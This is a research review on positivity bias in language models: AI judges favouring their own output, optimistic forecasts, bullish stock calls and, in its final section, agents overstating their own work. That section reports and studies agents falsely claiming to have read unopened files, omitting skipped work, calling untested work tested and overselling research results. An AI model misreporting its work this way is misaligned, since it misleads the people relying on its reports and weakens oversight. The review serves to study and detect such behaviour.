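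*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), a study of feedback on programming exercises, found a clearer difference between how a judge treats its own work and other people's. The researchers collected feedback on 90 students' answers from OpenAI's o1 model and nine teaching assistants. Three researchers scored the feedback out of 10 without knowing who had written it. They gave o1 an average of 8.5 and the assistants between 6.0 and 9.6. Only two assistants scored higher than o1.

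When o1 scored the same feedback, it gave its own work higher marks than the researchers had, and the human assistants' work lower marks. It was too harsh on the assistants, so this isn't a general positivity bias. A bias toward long answers doesn't easily explain the pattern either, because o1 rated two assistants about the same even though one wrote about three times as much per answer and the researchers scored that assistant 2.6 points higher.

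The experiment doesn't show whether o1 favours its own work or AI-written feedback in general. Chen and colleagues point to earlier research suggesting that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. If so, using a different model as the judge may not remove the bias, since models trained on similar text tend to write in similar ways.

Models show less self-preference when they judge code. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight older models write Java and Python functions, then judge those functions and others written by human programmers. Of the five most reliable judges, only GPT-4-turbo was significantly more lenient toward its own code than toward other models' code, and the difference was negligible in size.

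Crupi and colleagues also report that the judges overrated AI-written code and underrated human-written code. Part of that contrast comes from the study's design, which kept only human-written functions that passed the tests, so a judge could underrate them but not overrate them. A fairer comparison uses only correct code. GPT-4-turbo accepted 53% of the human-written Java functions and 72% of all correct Java functions, human and AI combined, so it must have accepted correct AI-written functions more often than human-written ones. This difference may be because the models mostly wrote correct code for the easier problems, where a judge is also less likely to err.

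### What separates lenient judges from harsh ones

Whether an AI judge catches a fault seems to depend heavily on the kind of fault. GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the incorrect Java functions in the main test by Crupi and colleagues. They then took functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had correctly accepted and planted a small bug in each. Both models rejected at least 88% of the altered functions. Planted bugs may be easier to spot because they break a program that otherwise makes sense, while an incorrect function written by a model can be a coherent solution to a slightly different problem.

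The comparison isn't perfect, because the planted bugs were all in functions that the models had already judged correctly, which were probably easier than average. When Crupi and colleagues rewrote the same functions without changing what they did, GPT-4-turbo wrongly rejected 21% of the Java versions and 36% of the Python ones.

Still, the difference between planted and genuine faults could explain part of the gap between the two large studies. Jin and Chen used HumanEval solutions with planted bugs, and their judges accepted few of them. Jain and colleagues used invalid comments that were genuine mistakes by language models, and their judges accepted most of them. A judge tested on planted faults may look much stricter than it will be in use.

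The roles described in the prompt may matter too. Jain and colleagues told their judges that a teaching assistant had written the comments, which gave the comments some authority, though they also warned that some might be invalid. Jin and Chen told their judges to act as a senior engineer who specialises in code review, which gave them a reason to look for problems. Nobody has swapped the two descriptions to see how much of the difference they explain.

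The same judge can lean toward accepting code in one programming language and toward rejecting it in another. GPT-4-turbo accepted 72% of the correct Java functions but only 46% of the correct Python ones, and it also accepted a smaller share of the incorrect functions in Python. It was poor at telling correct code from incorrect in both languages, with a sensitivity of about 0.6 for Java and 0.3 for Python.

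When an AI grader scores on a scale, whether it misses faults or invents them can depend on the pass mark. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* tested models on 597 drawings from a dementia screening test in which patients draw a clock. Human raters had scored the drawings from 0 to 5, with about 100 drawings at each score. The models compressed the scale, often giving a 1 to drawings that humans had scored 0 and a 4 to drawings that humans had scored 5. Neither showing 30 scored examples to GPT-5 nor taking the clinical terms out of the prompt removed the pattern.

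These models were lenient with the worst drawings, but most were harsh by the paper's standard, which counts a score of 3 or lower as a sign of impairment. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3 or lower to 72% of the drawings that deserved a 4 or 5, and Claude 4 Sonnet did so to 69%. They missed very few of the drawings that did show impairment. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a needless referral.

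Newer models aren't reliably more accurate or more lenient. Jain and colleagues found that their judges' estimates didn't improve steadily with release date. On the clock drawings, GPT-5.4 made larger errors on average than the older GPT-5. It was also harsher at the cut-off, giving a 3 or lower to 55% of the drawings that deserved a higher score, compared with 19% for GPT-5. A clinic that had set its threshold for GPT-5 would need to reset it before switching to GPT-5.4.

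## Whether forecasts and stock recommendations lean optimistic

Language models tested on real events tend to overestimate the chance that something will happen, whether or not it would be good news. The evidence that their forecasts favor good outcomes is weaker. Most models get a positive score on the main test of optimism, but that score may only reflect a tendency to accept whatever outcome the question mentions. In live trading, three models recommended buying far more often than selling, as did the investor testing them.

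### Asking about success and failure separately

OptimismBench, the test by Cho and Koshiyama mentioned earlier, uses 60 short scenarios about study, business, work projects, health habits, public policy and everyday life. In one of them, a student has attended most classes and reviewed the material but still finds some topics unfamiliar. The model estimates the chance that the student passes the exam. Separately, it reads the same scenario and estimates the chance that the student doesn't pass. Cho and Koshiyama ask each question at least five times, then compare the two estimates:

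Skew = success − (100 − failure)

GPT-5.4 once answered 72 for passing and 20 for not passing, which gives a score of 72 − (100 − 20) = −8. The startup in the paper's abstract, with 70 for success and 15 for failure, scores 70 − (100 − 15) = −15. A negative score is pessimistic, but the abstract calls the missing 15 points a distortion without giving the sign, so a reader could easily mistake the result for optimism.

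Averaged over the scenarios, Skew was positive for 14 of the 16 models in the main comparison:

| Model | Skew | Model | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | +16.6 | Mistral Small | +9.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +13.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | +6.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +13.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.1 |
| Mistral Large | +12.2 | Gemini Flash 3 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | +11.2 | GLM-4.5-Air | +5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +10.3 | Gemini Pro 3.1 | +4.2 |
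| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +9.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 |

These scores seem to reflect stable traits of the models. In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, each model's Skew had the same sign in every language. Cho and Koshiyama also broke down six models' scores by topic, and only Haiku's changed sign, with a score just below zero on the academic scenarios.

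### Optimism or agreement

It is less clear that the trait is optimism. Suppose the true chance of success is p. An optimistic model adds some number of points, o, to its estimate of success and takes the same number off its estimate of failure. A model that leans towards whatever outcome the question names adds a points to both. A model that does both of these things answers

success = p + o + a

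failure = (100 − p) − o + a

Adding the two answers and subtracting 100 gives

Skew = 2a

The optimism cancels out, leaving only the agreement. Skew can detect optimism only if optimism affects the two answers unequally, for example when a model exaggerates the chance of success but judges the chance of failure accurately. If optimism works as it does in these equations, the paired questions measure only agreement, although Cho and Koshiyama say the questions separate optimism from agreement.

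Taking half the difference between the answers removes the agreement:

(success − failure) ÷ 2 = p − 50 + o

Adding 50 to this gives the model's estimate of success without the agreement. Cho and Koshiyama published the average answers of six models from a smaller run, so this is easy to work out:

| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Success without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
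| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

The large differences in Skew almost disappear. Sonnet, which had seemed pessimistic, comes out slightly more optimistic than Gemini Pro 3.1. GPT-5.4 has a Skew of almost +10 but rates failure as slightly more likely than success. None of the six models meets Cho and Koshiyama's standard for classical optimism, which requires an average above 50 for success and below 50 for failure. Despite their positive Skews, Haiku and Gemini Pro show the reverse pattern, which the paper classes as pessimism.

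This doesn't show that the models' forecasts are realistic, because the scenarios are invented and nobody knows the true success rates. If students, startups and exercise plans like these succeed only 35% of the time, all six models' forecasts are much too optimistic.

Survey researchers have long known of a similar tendency in people, called acquiescence bias, in which some respondents agree with a statement regardless of its content. Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for the size of the effect. Not all language models show this bias. Braun found that models leaned towards "No" on questions in English, and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no. If Skew measures something similar, the negative scores of a few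 models aren't surprising.

### What the controls rule out

As a control, Cho and Koshiyama wrote 15 items that state or imply the exact odds, such as a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants. Every model gave the right figure, and Skew was zero. So the models can work out that a 25% chance of success means a 75% chance of failure. But optimism and agreement can have little effect on an answer that the question already supplies.

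The test of perspective, described earlier, found little sign of flattery. Under the standard instructions, models had to act as outside observers and ignore whether an outcome would be good or bad. If those instructions stayed in place during this test, they may have suppressed the flattery the test was meant to detect.

Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. They compare this drop of about 3.6 points with the model's Skew of +10 and conclude that the warning removed about a third of the bias. But the two figures aren't comparable. If both the success and the failure estimates fell by 3.6 points, Skew fell by 7.2, which is more than two-thirds. Correcting for optimism would also mean lowering the estimate of success and raising the estimate of failure by the same amount,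 which would leave Skew unchanged.

Small changes to a scenario had much larger effects than the warning. Adding one encouraging sentence, such as that the student had already answered several practice questions correctly, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points. Adding one discouraging sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. Someone who describes their own plan to a chatbot will probably include several encouraging sentences, so the forecast could be too hopeful even if the model has no bias.

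In a smaller trial with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked how strongly each model would recommend acting and, separately, how strongly it would recommend not acting. Six models had negative Skews, from −13 to −69, which they interpret as caution. The formula has the same problem here. GPT-5.4's score of −37 means that its two recommendations added up to about 63 out of a possible 200, so it endorsed neither option strongly.

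### Consistency and accuracy

If a model's estimates for success and failure add up to more than 100, at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose it gives 57 for success and 56 for failure. Someone who trusts both estimates should be willing to pay 57p for a bet that pays £1 on success and 56p for one that pays £1 on failure. They would spend £1.13 and be certain to get back £1, so the seller would make 13p without knowing which estimate was wrong. Philosophers and economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

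*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to share prices. It put 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B about each of 100 combinations of a stock and a day, then looked for bets that would make money whatever the price did. Such bets guaranteed a profit of at least 0.1% of the money staked in 48 of the 100 cases, and at least 1% in six. The average was about 0.2%. The paper reports the accuracy of 15 models alongside these profits, because consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. For example, a forecaster whose forecasts are consistent but too optimistic would lose money to anyone who knew the true odds, even though no Dutch book could be made against them.

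### Forecasts of real events

Forecasts of real events, unlike those of invented scenarios, can be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, after the outcomes were known. The error for each question was the model's probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average error was +0.118 for GPT-4o, +0.071 for Claude and +0.140 for Gemini, so all three overestimated the chance of yes by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

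Part of this could come from caution. If 35% of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who knows nothing and answers 50% to every question will be 15 points too high on average, even with no preference for yes. The three models did much better than that forecaster, but they may still have stayed too close to 50% when unsure, which would be the forecasting equivalent of rating compression.

A lean towards yes is also different from optimism, since the event could be a peace treaty or a war. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) found a lean towards dramatic events in forecasts of whether Russia would capture particular places in Ukraine. The models' estimates of the chance of capture were 2.0 points above prices on Polymarket, a betting site, without news, and 3.4 points above them after the models read news in English. The prices themselves were 3.5 points too high, and only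 3 of 65 such markets ended in a capture. In their reasoning, the models wrote about what would happen "if Russia succeeds" 60 times, and never about what would happen if Ukraine did. A model that reads a lot about one side's attacks may overestimate their chance of success, regardless of which side it favours.

To isolate optimism, researchers need to compare questions where yes is good news with questions where it isn't. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) came close to this with human bettors, comparing markets on whether people would achieve their own goals with markets on other events. A week after a market opened, bettors overestimated both kinds of event, but personal goals more. Goals priced at 50% were achieved 38% of the time, while other events at that price happened 41% to 43% of the time. The goals had if anything been slightly underpriced when the markets opened, so the extra optimism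 appeared as people traded.

The same comparison would be easy to run with language models, but no one has done it yet. The errors in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* show that three models overpredicted events. They don't establish that the models overpredicted good outcomes in particular.

### How accurate the best systems are

The best AI forecasting systems now do about as well as professional forecasters. In Metaculus's tournaments, developers enter bots that look up the news and combine answers from one or more language models. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individual professionals still had an edge, as four of the ten beat every bot.

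Like other accuracy scores, these can't show whether the bots lean one way, and a steady lean can cost surprisingly little. With the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, a forecaster who overstates a true probability p by b expects a score of

p × (1 − p) + b²

where lower is better. If an event has a 30% chance and the forecaster says 40%, the expected score rises only from 0.21 to 0.22. Answering 50% would give 0.25. Metaculus uses a different scoring rule, but it too combines all errors into one number.

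The bots' designers may also have corrected for a lean. In the prompt for its own bots, Metaculus tells them to put extra weight on the status quo, because "the world changes slowly most of the time", and to describe a scenario that ends in no before one that ends in yes. Both instructions should reduce any tendency to expect too much to happen. In the spring 2026 tournament, the bot team was 2.5 points behind the professionals on yes-or-no questions and 3.5 points ahead on numeric questions. Metaculus warns against reading much into this, because there were only 63 yes-or-no questions and 21 numeric ones.

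Another benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says that the best models have probably caught up. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some models may be copying betting market prices, noting that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection matters here because a model that copies market prices will copy the bettors' optimism as well as their knowledge.

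### Live stock recommendations

Stock recommendations ask for a decision instead of a probability. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, analysed daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large stocks listed in the United States, from February to November 2026. The calls were live, so the models couldn't have learned the outcomes in training. Zhang counted a Buy as right if the stock was higher about a month later, and a Sell as right if it was lower. The "calm" column below covers days when the Nasdaq-100 index had not fallen over the previous month, and the last column covers days when it had:

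| Source | Buy and Sell calls | Share of Sells | Right when calm | Right after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1,109 | 1.8% | 48.1% | 62.8% |
| Gemini | 685 | 8.5% | 49.7% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek | 746 | 27.5% | 55.8% | 62.1% |
| Zhang's own calls | 833 | 0.4% | 51.3% | 65.8% |
| How often the stocks rose | – | – | 53.2% | 61.9% |

When all three models made a call on the same stock and day, they unanimously recommended Buy 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% after a fall. These percentages overstate how similar the models were, because Zhang doesn't count Holds as calls, and all three models made a call on only 189 occasions. More than a quarter of DeepSeek's calls overall were Sells, compared with at most 3 of 100 in calm markets when the other two models also made a call. So when DeepSeek recommended selling, at least one of the others had usually made no call, probably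 in many cases because it recommended Hold.

A high share of Buys doesn't prove that a model is too optimistic, either. These stocks rose more often than they fell, so a model with no information about a particular stock would be right most often by always recommending Buy. Suppose a model estimates each stock's chance of rising, and its estimates average 54% with a standard deviation of two points. If it recommends Buy whenever the estimate is above 50%, it will do so about 98% of the time, even if its estimates are accurate.

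Accuracy is a better test, and the results are mixed. In calm markets, Claude was right 5 points less often than the stocks rose, so its Buys did worse than random picks from the list. After a fall, all three models were right about as often as the stocks rose. When all three rated a stock a Buy, they were right 61.9% of the time in calm markets and 69.0% after a fall, about 9 and 7 points more often than the stocks rose. In calm markets, Claude was right only about 45% of the time when at least one of the other models made no call on the stock, so it seems to have been too bullish mainly in those cases. The numbers are rough because calls on neighbouring days cover nearly the same month and technology stocks tend to move together.

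A reluctance to sell can be expensive even if each Buy is reasonable. Zhang simulated spending $500,000 on every Buy and never selling. Following Claude's recommendations lost $63.9 million on purchases of $544.2 million by late November, after the Nasdaq-100 had fallen nearly 20% in about six weeks. Following Zhang's own calls lost $24.9 million on purchases of $414.8 million. DeepSeek recommended fewer Buys as the market fell, while Claude's share of Buys stayed high in every month.

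These results come from one investor's system, one sell-off and a short list of mostly technology stocks. Zhang chose which stocks to follow and added more during the year, so the list isn't a neutral sample. His own 830 Buys and 3 Sells suggest that it contained few stocks he disliked.

In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked seven older models what to invest in and found that they repeatedly recommended a few products, including Apple and Microsoft shares. This shows which stocks the models favour, but not how optimistic the models are, because the question assumed that the user wanted to buy.

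Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, came closer to testing for optimism. They gave six models equally strong arguments for buying and selling each of 427 large American stocks, and made the models choose ten times per stock. The choices could reveal a lean towards buying, but the paper's preference score doesn't distinguish it from a lean towards selling. Nine Buys and one Sell score 0.8, the same as one Buy and nine Sells. Lee and colleagues conclude that most models prefer the largest companies, but the scores show only that the models were more consistent about those companies, whether they mostly chose Buy or Sell.

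### The optimism of human analysts

Professional analysts are about as bullish as Zhang. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) collected 8,868 of their reports, of which 72% rated the company bullish and 0.3% bearish. If we exclude neutral ratings, as Zhang excludes Holds, 0.4% of the analysts' ratings were bearish, the same share as in Zhang's calls. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all recommended selling more often than the analysts did, although on a different set of stocks.

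Hu and Zhao attribute the analysts' optimism to overconfidence and to incentives such as their employers' ties to investment banking. To judge the ratings, they sorted the stocks by their later returns and labelled about 30% bullish, 30% bearish and 40% neutral. The method fixes these percentages in advance, so it would make analysts look too optimistic in any period when most companies did well. It is a reasonable standard for an investor choosing between stocks, because only some stocks can do better than the rest.

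Language models mostly repeated the analysts' views. When Hu and Zhao gave them the analysts' reports and asked for their own ratings, GPT-5's rating matched the analyst's 94.6% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet's did 90.6% of the time. Removing the sentence that stated the analyst's rating lowered these figures only to 87.4% and 79.5%, because the rest of the report still supported that rating. With the sentence included, the models' ratings matched later returns about 33% of the time, roughly as often as the analysts' did and less than the 40% that answering "neutral" every time would have scored.

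A model that reads a bullish report and gives a bullish rating has understood the report correctly and shows no positivity bias relative to it, but the rating is far too favourable compared with later returns. AI summaries of earnings calls, in which executives present their company's results to investors, could have the same problem, since the executives have every reason to sound confident. Making these summaries more faithful wouldn't help. Hu and Zhao improved results slightly by filtering out source sentences with strongly opinionated wording, which raised some models' accuracy by 2 to 4 points.

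### Why Claude looks both pessimistic and bullish

Of the 16 models in OptimismBench's main comparison, only Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had negative scores, yet Claude was the most bullish of the three models in Zhang's study. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Sonnet's score is negative because its estimates for success and failure add up to about 92, which reflects low agreement with either outcome more than pessimism about success. With the effect of agreement removed, its estimate of success was close to those of the other models.

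The tasks also reward different things. A Buy requires only that the model consider the stock more likely to rise than fall, and these stocks usually did rise. A model that was slightly too pessimistic about every company could still recommend buying all of them. Claude made far more Buy and Sell calls than Gemini or DeepSeek, so it apparently used Hold less often, and some of its Buys may have been stocks the other two would have rated Hold. The model behind Zhang's calls may not have been Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, at least not for the whole nine months, and another model from the same developer, Haiku 4.5, had a positive Skew.

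Researchers could separate these explanations by asking one version of Claude three things about each stock on the same day: the chance that it will rise, the chance that it will fall, and whether to buy, hold or sell. The two probabilities together would show whether Claude agrees too readily or too reluctantly, and comparing them with later prices would show whether it is too optimistic. The recommendations would show how confident Claude has to be before it says to buy.

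## Whether AI agents overstate their own work

AI agents often claim to have done more than they did. An agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, opening files and running commands, and then reports back to the person who asked. Researchers can detect overclaiming by comparing the report with a log of what the agent did. Agents overclaim in file reviews, everyday programming and research, but only some of this overclaiming resembles the generosity of a lenient reviewer.

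### Reviews of files the agent never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on OverclaimBench, a set of five reviewing tasks. The agents had to audit the security of a billing service, review a company's cloud set-up, decide whether a payments service was ready for release, vet 240 mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's next round of work from 519 documents. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the first three, for a total of 1,140 runs.

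All the tasks were feasible because nothing was broken or missing and each collection of files was small enough for the eight commercial models to process at once. The prompts included a request for the agents to state the scope of their review, but no pressure to claim success.

A program then checked the log of each run for lines of text that occur in only one file. It counted a file as touched if at least one of those lines had reached the agent. This test is lenient, since a search that returned a single line of a long file was enough.

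If an agent had left files unopened, an AI judge (Claude Opus 4.8) compared its report with a list of those files and classified the report as an admission, an omission or an explicit overclaim. In an admission, the agent tells the reader about the gap. Claude Opus 5, for example, read 74 of the 240 proofs closely and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you". In an omission, the agent does not mention the gap, but does not claim to have read everything either. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but did not mention that it had opened only 136 of them. In an explicit overclaim, the agent says it read files it never opened. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported reading them all in full.

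The agents left files untouched in 67.9% of runs. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% misled the reader, 52.8% through an explicit overclaim and 27.5% through omission. The table shows the results for each model, out of 100 runs (40 for Gemini):

| Model | Every file touched | Admission | Omission | Explicit overclaim | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
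| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
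| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

The models mislead in different ways. Grok made the fewest false claims but usually didn't disclose what it had skipped. Opus 5 always disclosed what it had skipped but made a false claim in more than a third of its runs. A test that counted only false claims would therefore rank Grok as the most honest model by far.

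The judge's verdicts were at least consistent. Smyth and colleagues had it judge each incomplete review eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the differences were over whether a misleading report was an omission or an explicit overclaim, which doesn't affect the 80.4% figure.

These rates come from demanding tasks, and agents may overclaim much less in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files partly because agents didn't reliably overclaim with smaller ones. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

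Small changes to the instructions can also make a large difference. In the main test, Opus 5 touched every file in 39 of 100 runs and never used subagents (helper agents that work on part of a task). In a second experiment, the prompt for the same tasks told it to do all the work itself without subagents. It then touched every file in 72 runs, and its misleading reports fell from 36 to 21. Opus 5 evidently could have finished many of the reviews it cut short.

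### Subagents and missed defects

The second experiment tested whether subagents help. Six Claude and GPT models did the tasks 100 times each without subagents and 100 times with them. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600.

When agents used subagents, the share of all runs that produced misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31%, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. The reviews that were still incomplete were more likely to mislead, with the share rising from 80.7% to 93.8%.

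Explicit overclaims also became less common among the incomplete reviews, while omissions roughly doubled. One possible reason is that the main agent didn't know what its subagents had skipped. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic, the developer of Claude, acknowledging that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

To find out whether the unread files mattered, Smyth and colleagues had planted between one and four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm that someone had switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4%, so the first rate is about 1.8 times the second. (The paper's discussion describes this as being 1.8 times more likely to miss at least one defect, but the figures count defects, not runs.)

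Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they hadn't, so the misses came from incomplete reading, not from the false claims. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, 76.8%, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hardest to spot. This mixture of tasks also makes the 1.8% figure rough. Admitting a gap is still useful, because a reader who believes an agent read everything has no reason to ask someone to check the 113 proofs it skipped.

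### Reports on everyday programming

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations between software developers and agents. They first collected cases in which a developer challenged something in an agent's report and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories, with a few claims in more than one:

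| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported that all changes to a web page were in place, but some of the page's controls were unchanged |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one component for a loss of sound without ruling out the others |
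| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported a new release as healthy, based on a check of the old one |

In a typical case of overstated success, a developer asked an agent to fix a program that kept failing because its database tables didn't exist. The agent added code to create the tables and, without checking that it worked, reported that this "ensures tables exist". The developer restarted the program and got the same errors. The new code split its database instructions into chunks and threw away any chunk that began with a comment, which all of them did.

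Developers needed an average of 4.3 more messages to resolve problems like this. The agents' recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes, with a median of 5.6 minutes.

Complaints can't show how common the problem is, so Yang and colleagues also examined 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and three or more in 57. The standard was strict, since a claim could be counted merely for going beyond the evidence in the log.

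The researchers then built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. When they simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in the same reports, it caught 59.7%, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. FaithDetector scored 93.1% on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful claims, compared with 80.4% for the simple request.

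These rates imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims in the comparison were unfaithful, and that FaithDetector missed about 63 of them and raised about 42 false alarms. Some false alarms came from too strict a standard of proof. In one case, FaithDetector flagged a claim because the agent hadn't confirmed that a file existed, even though the command it ran normally creates that file.

### Research write-ups and developers' own tests

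Agents also oversell their research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method devised by human researchers, which the models hadn't seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of that method's gains, and Fable's brought no improvement.

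Neither write-up made this clear. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Fable mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both models also described their methods in detail as if they were new and useful, and barely acknowledged the existing work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups contained no directly false statements, so most of this would count as omission in OverclaimBench's terms.

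Developers describe similar behaviour in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, includes a case in which Claude said it had tested some work end to end when it hadn't. In another, it reported a software release as healthy without checking properly. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), which covers the card's findings from 886 sessions of real work at Anthropic, the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

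OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though it describes the absolute rates as low. Smyth and colleagues point out that the card also lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour found in coding work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the highest rate for any type of misbehaviour at about 0.25% of coding tasks taken from OpenAI's own staff.

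That is far lower than in OverclaimBench, where the three GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 56% to 75% of runs. But the two figures measure different things, since many everyday tasks are short and give an agent little to overclaim about, while OverclaimBench consists of long reviews and checks every file.

### Whether overclaiming is a form of positivity bias

If agents' errors about their own work mostly make it seem better than it is, overclaiming is a positivity bias by definition, but its cause is disputed. Agents may judge their own work as a lenient reviewer judges a paper, for example by concluding that a program does what the user wanted because it runs. Or they may have learned to make work look finished, regardless of what they know about it. Smyth and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, which they take from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

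They suggest two ways in which training could produce this habit. If the grader can't tell finished work from a convincing claim that it is finished, both earn the same reward, and admitting that the work is unfinished may earn less. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so quick to finish that agents always did what they claimed, and so never had to learn that the claim depends on having done the work. OverclaimBench wasn't designed to test either explanation.

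The two explanations differ on what the agent knows. In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If agents had simply lost track of which files they had opened, false claims should have been rarer among those that had read very little. The research experiment provides more direct evidence of what the agent knew, because Fable wrote in its notes that its repeated runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Owen and Bye still leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

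In other cases the agent seems not to have known that it had failed. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 run parts of a fictional company through its business software. One task required the agent to buy only from American suppliers. The agent picked suppliers with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names and never looked at their addresses. The software rejects badly written commands but accepts purchases that break company policy, so the agent saw no sign of its mistake. Ivanov and colleagues argue that agents learn to assume a task has succeeded if their code runs.

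Overclaiming therefore seems to cover two errors. The first is inferring too much from what the agent has checked, as with the suppliers and the database tables. This looks like the weak fault-finding that makes some AI judges lenient. The second is giving a false account of what the agent did, which is harder to explain as leniency. The first may be more common in everyday work, since only 13 of the 339 claims in Yang and colleagues' first collection misstated whether an action had taken place or what it had changed. But the second may be undercounted, because a developer is much more likely to notice that a program still crashes than that the agent left a file unread.

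An agent can also overstate its own work while judging someone else's harshly. In one review of the payments service, Opus 5 found three of the four planted defects but claimed to have read all 221 modules, "not a sample", when it had left 46 unopened. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude concluded from a test it never ran that it had found a security flaw. That error could come from a habit of claiming results, but not from a bias towards good news, because a security flaw is bad news.

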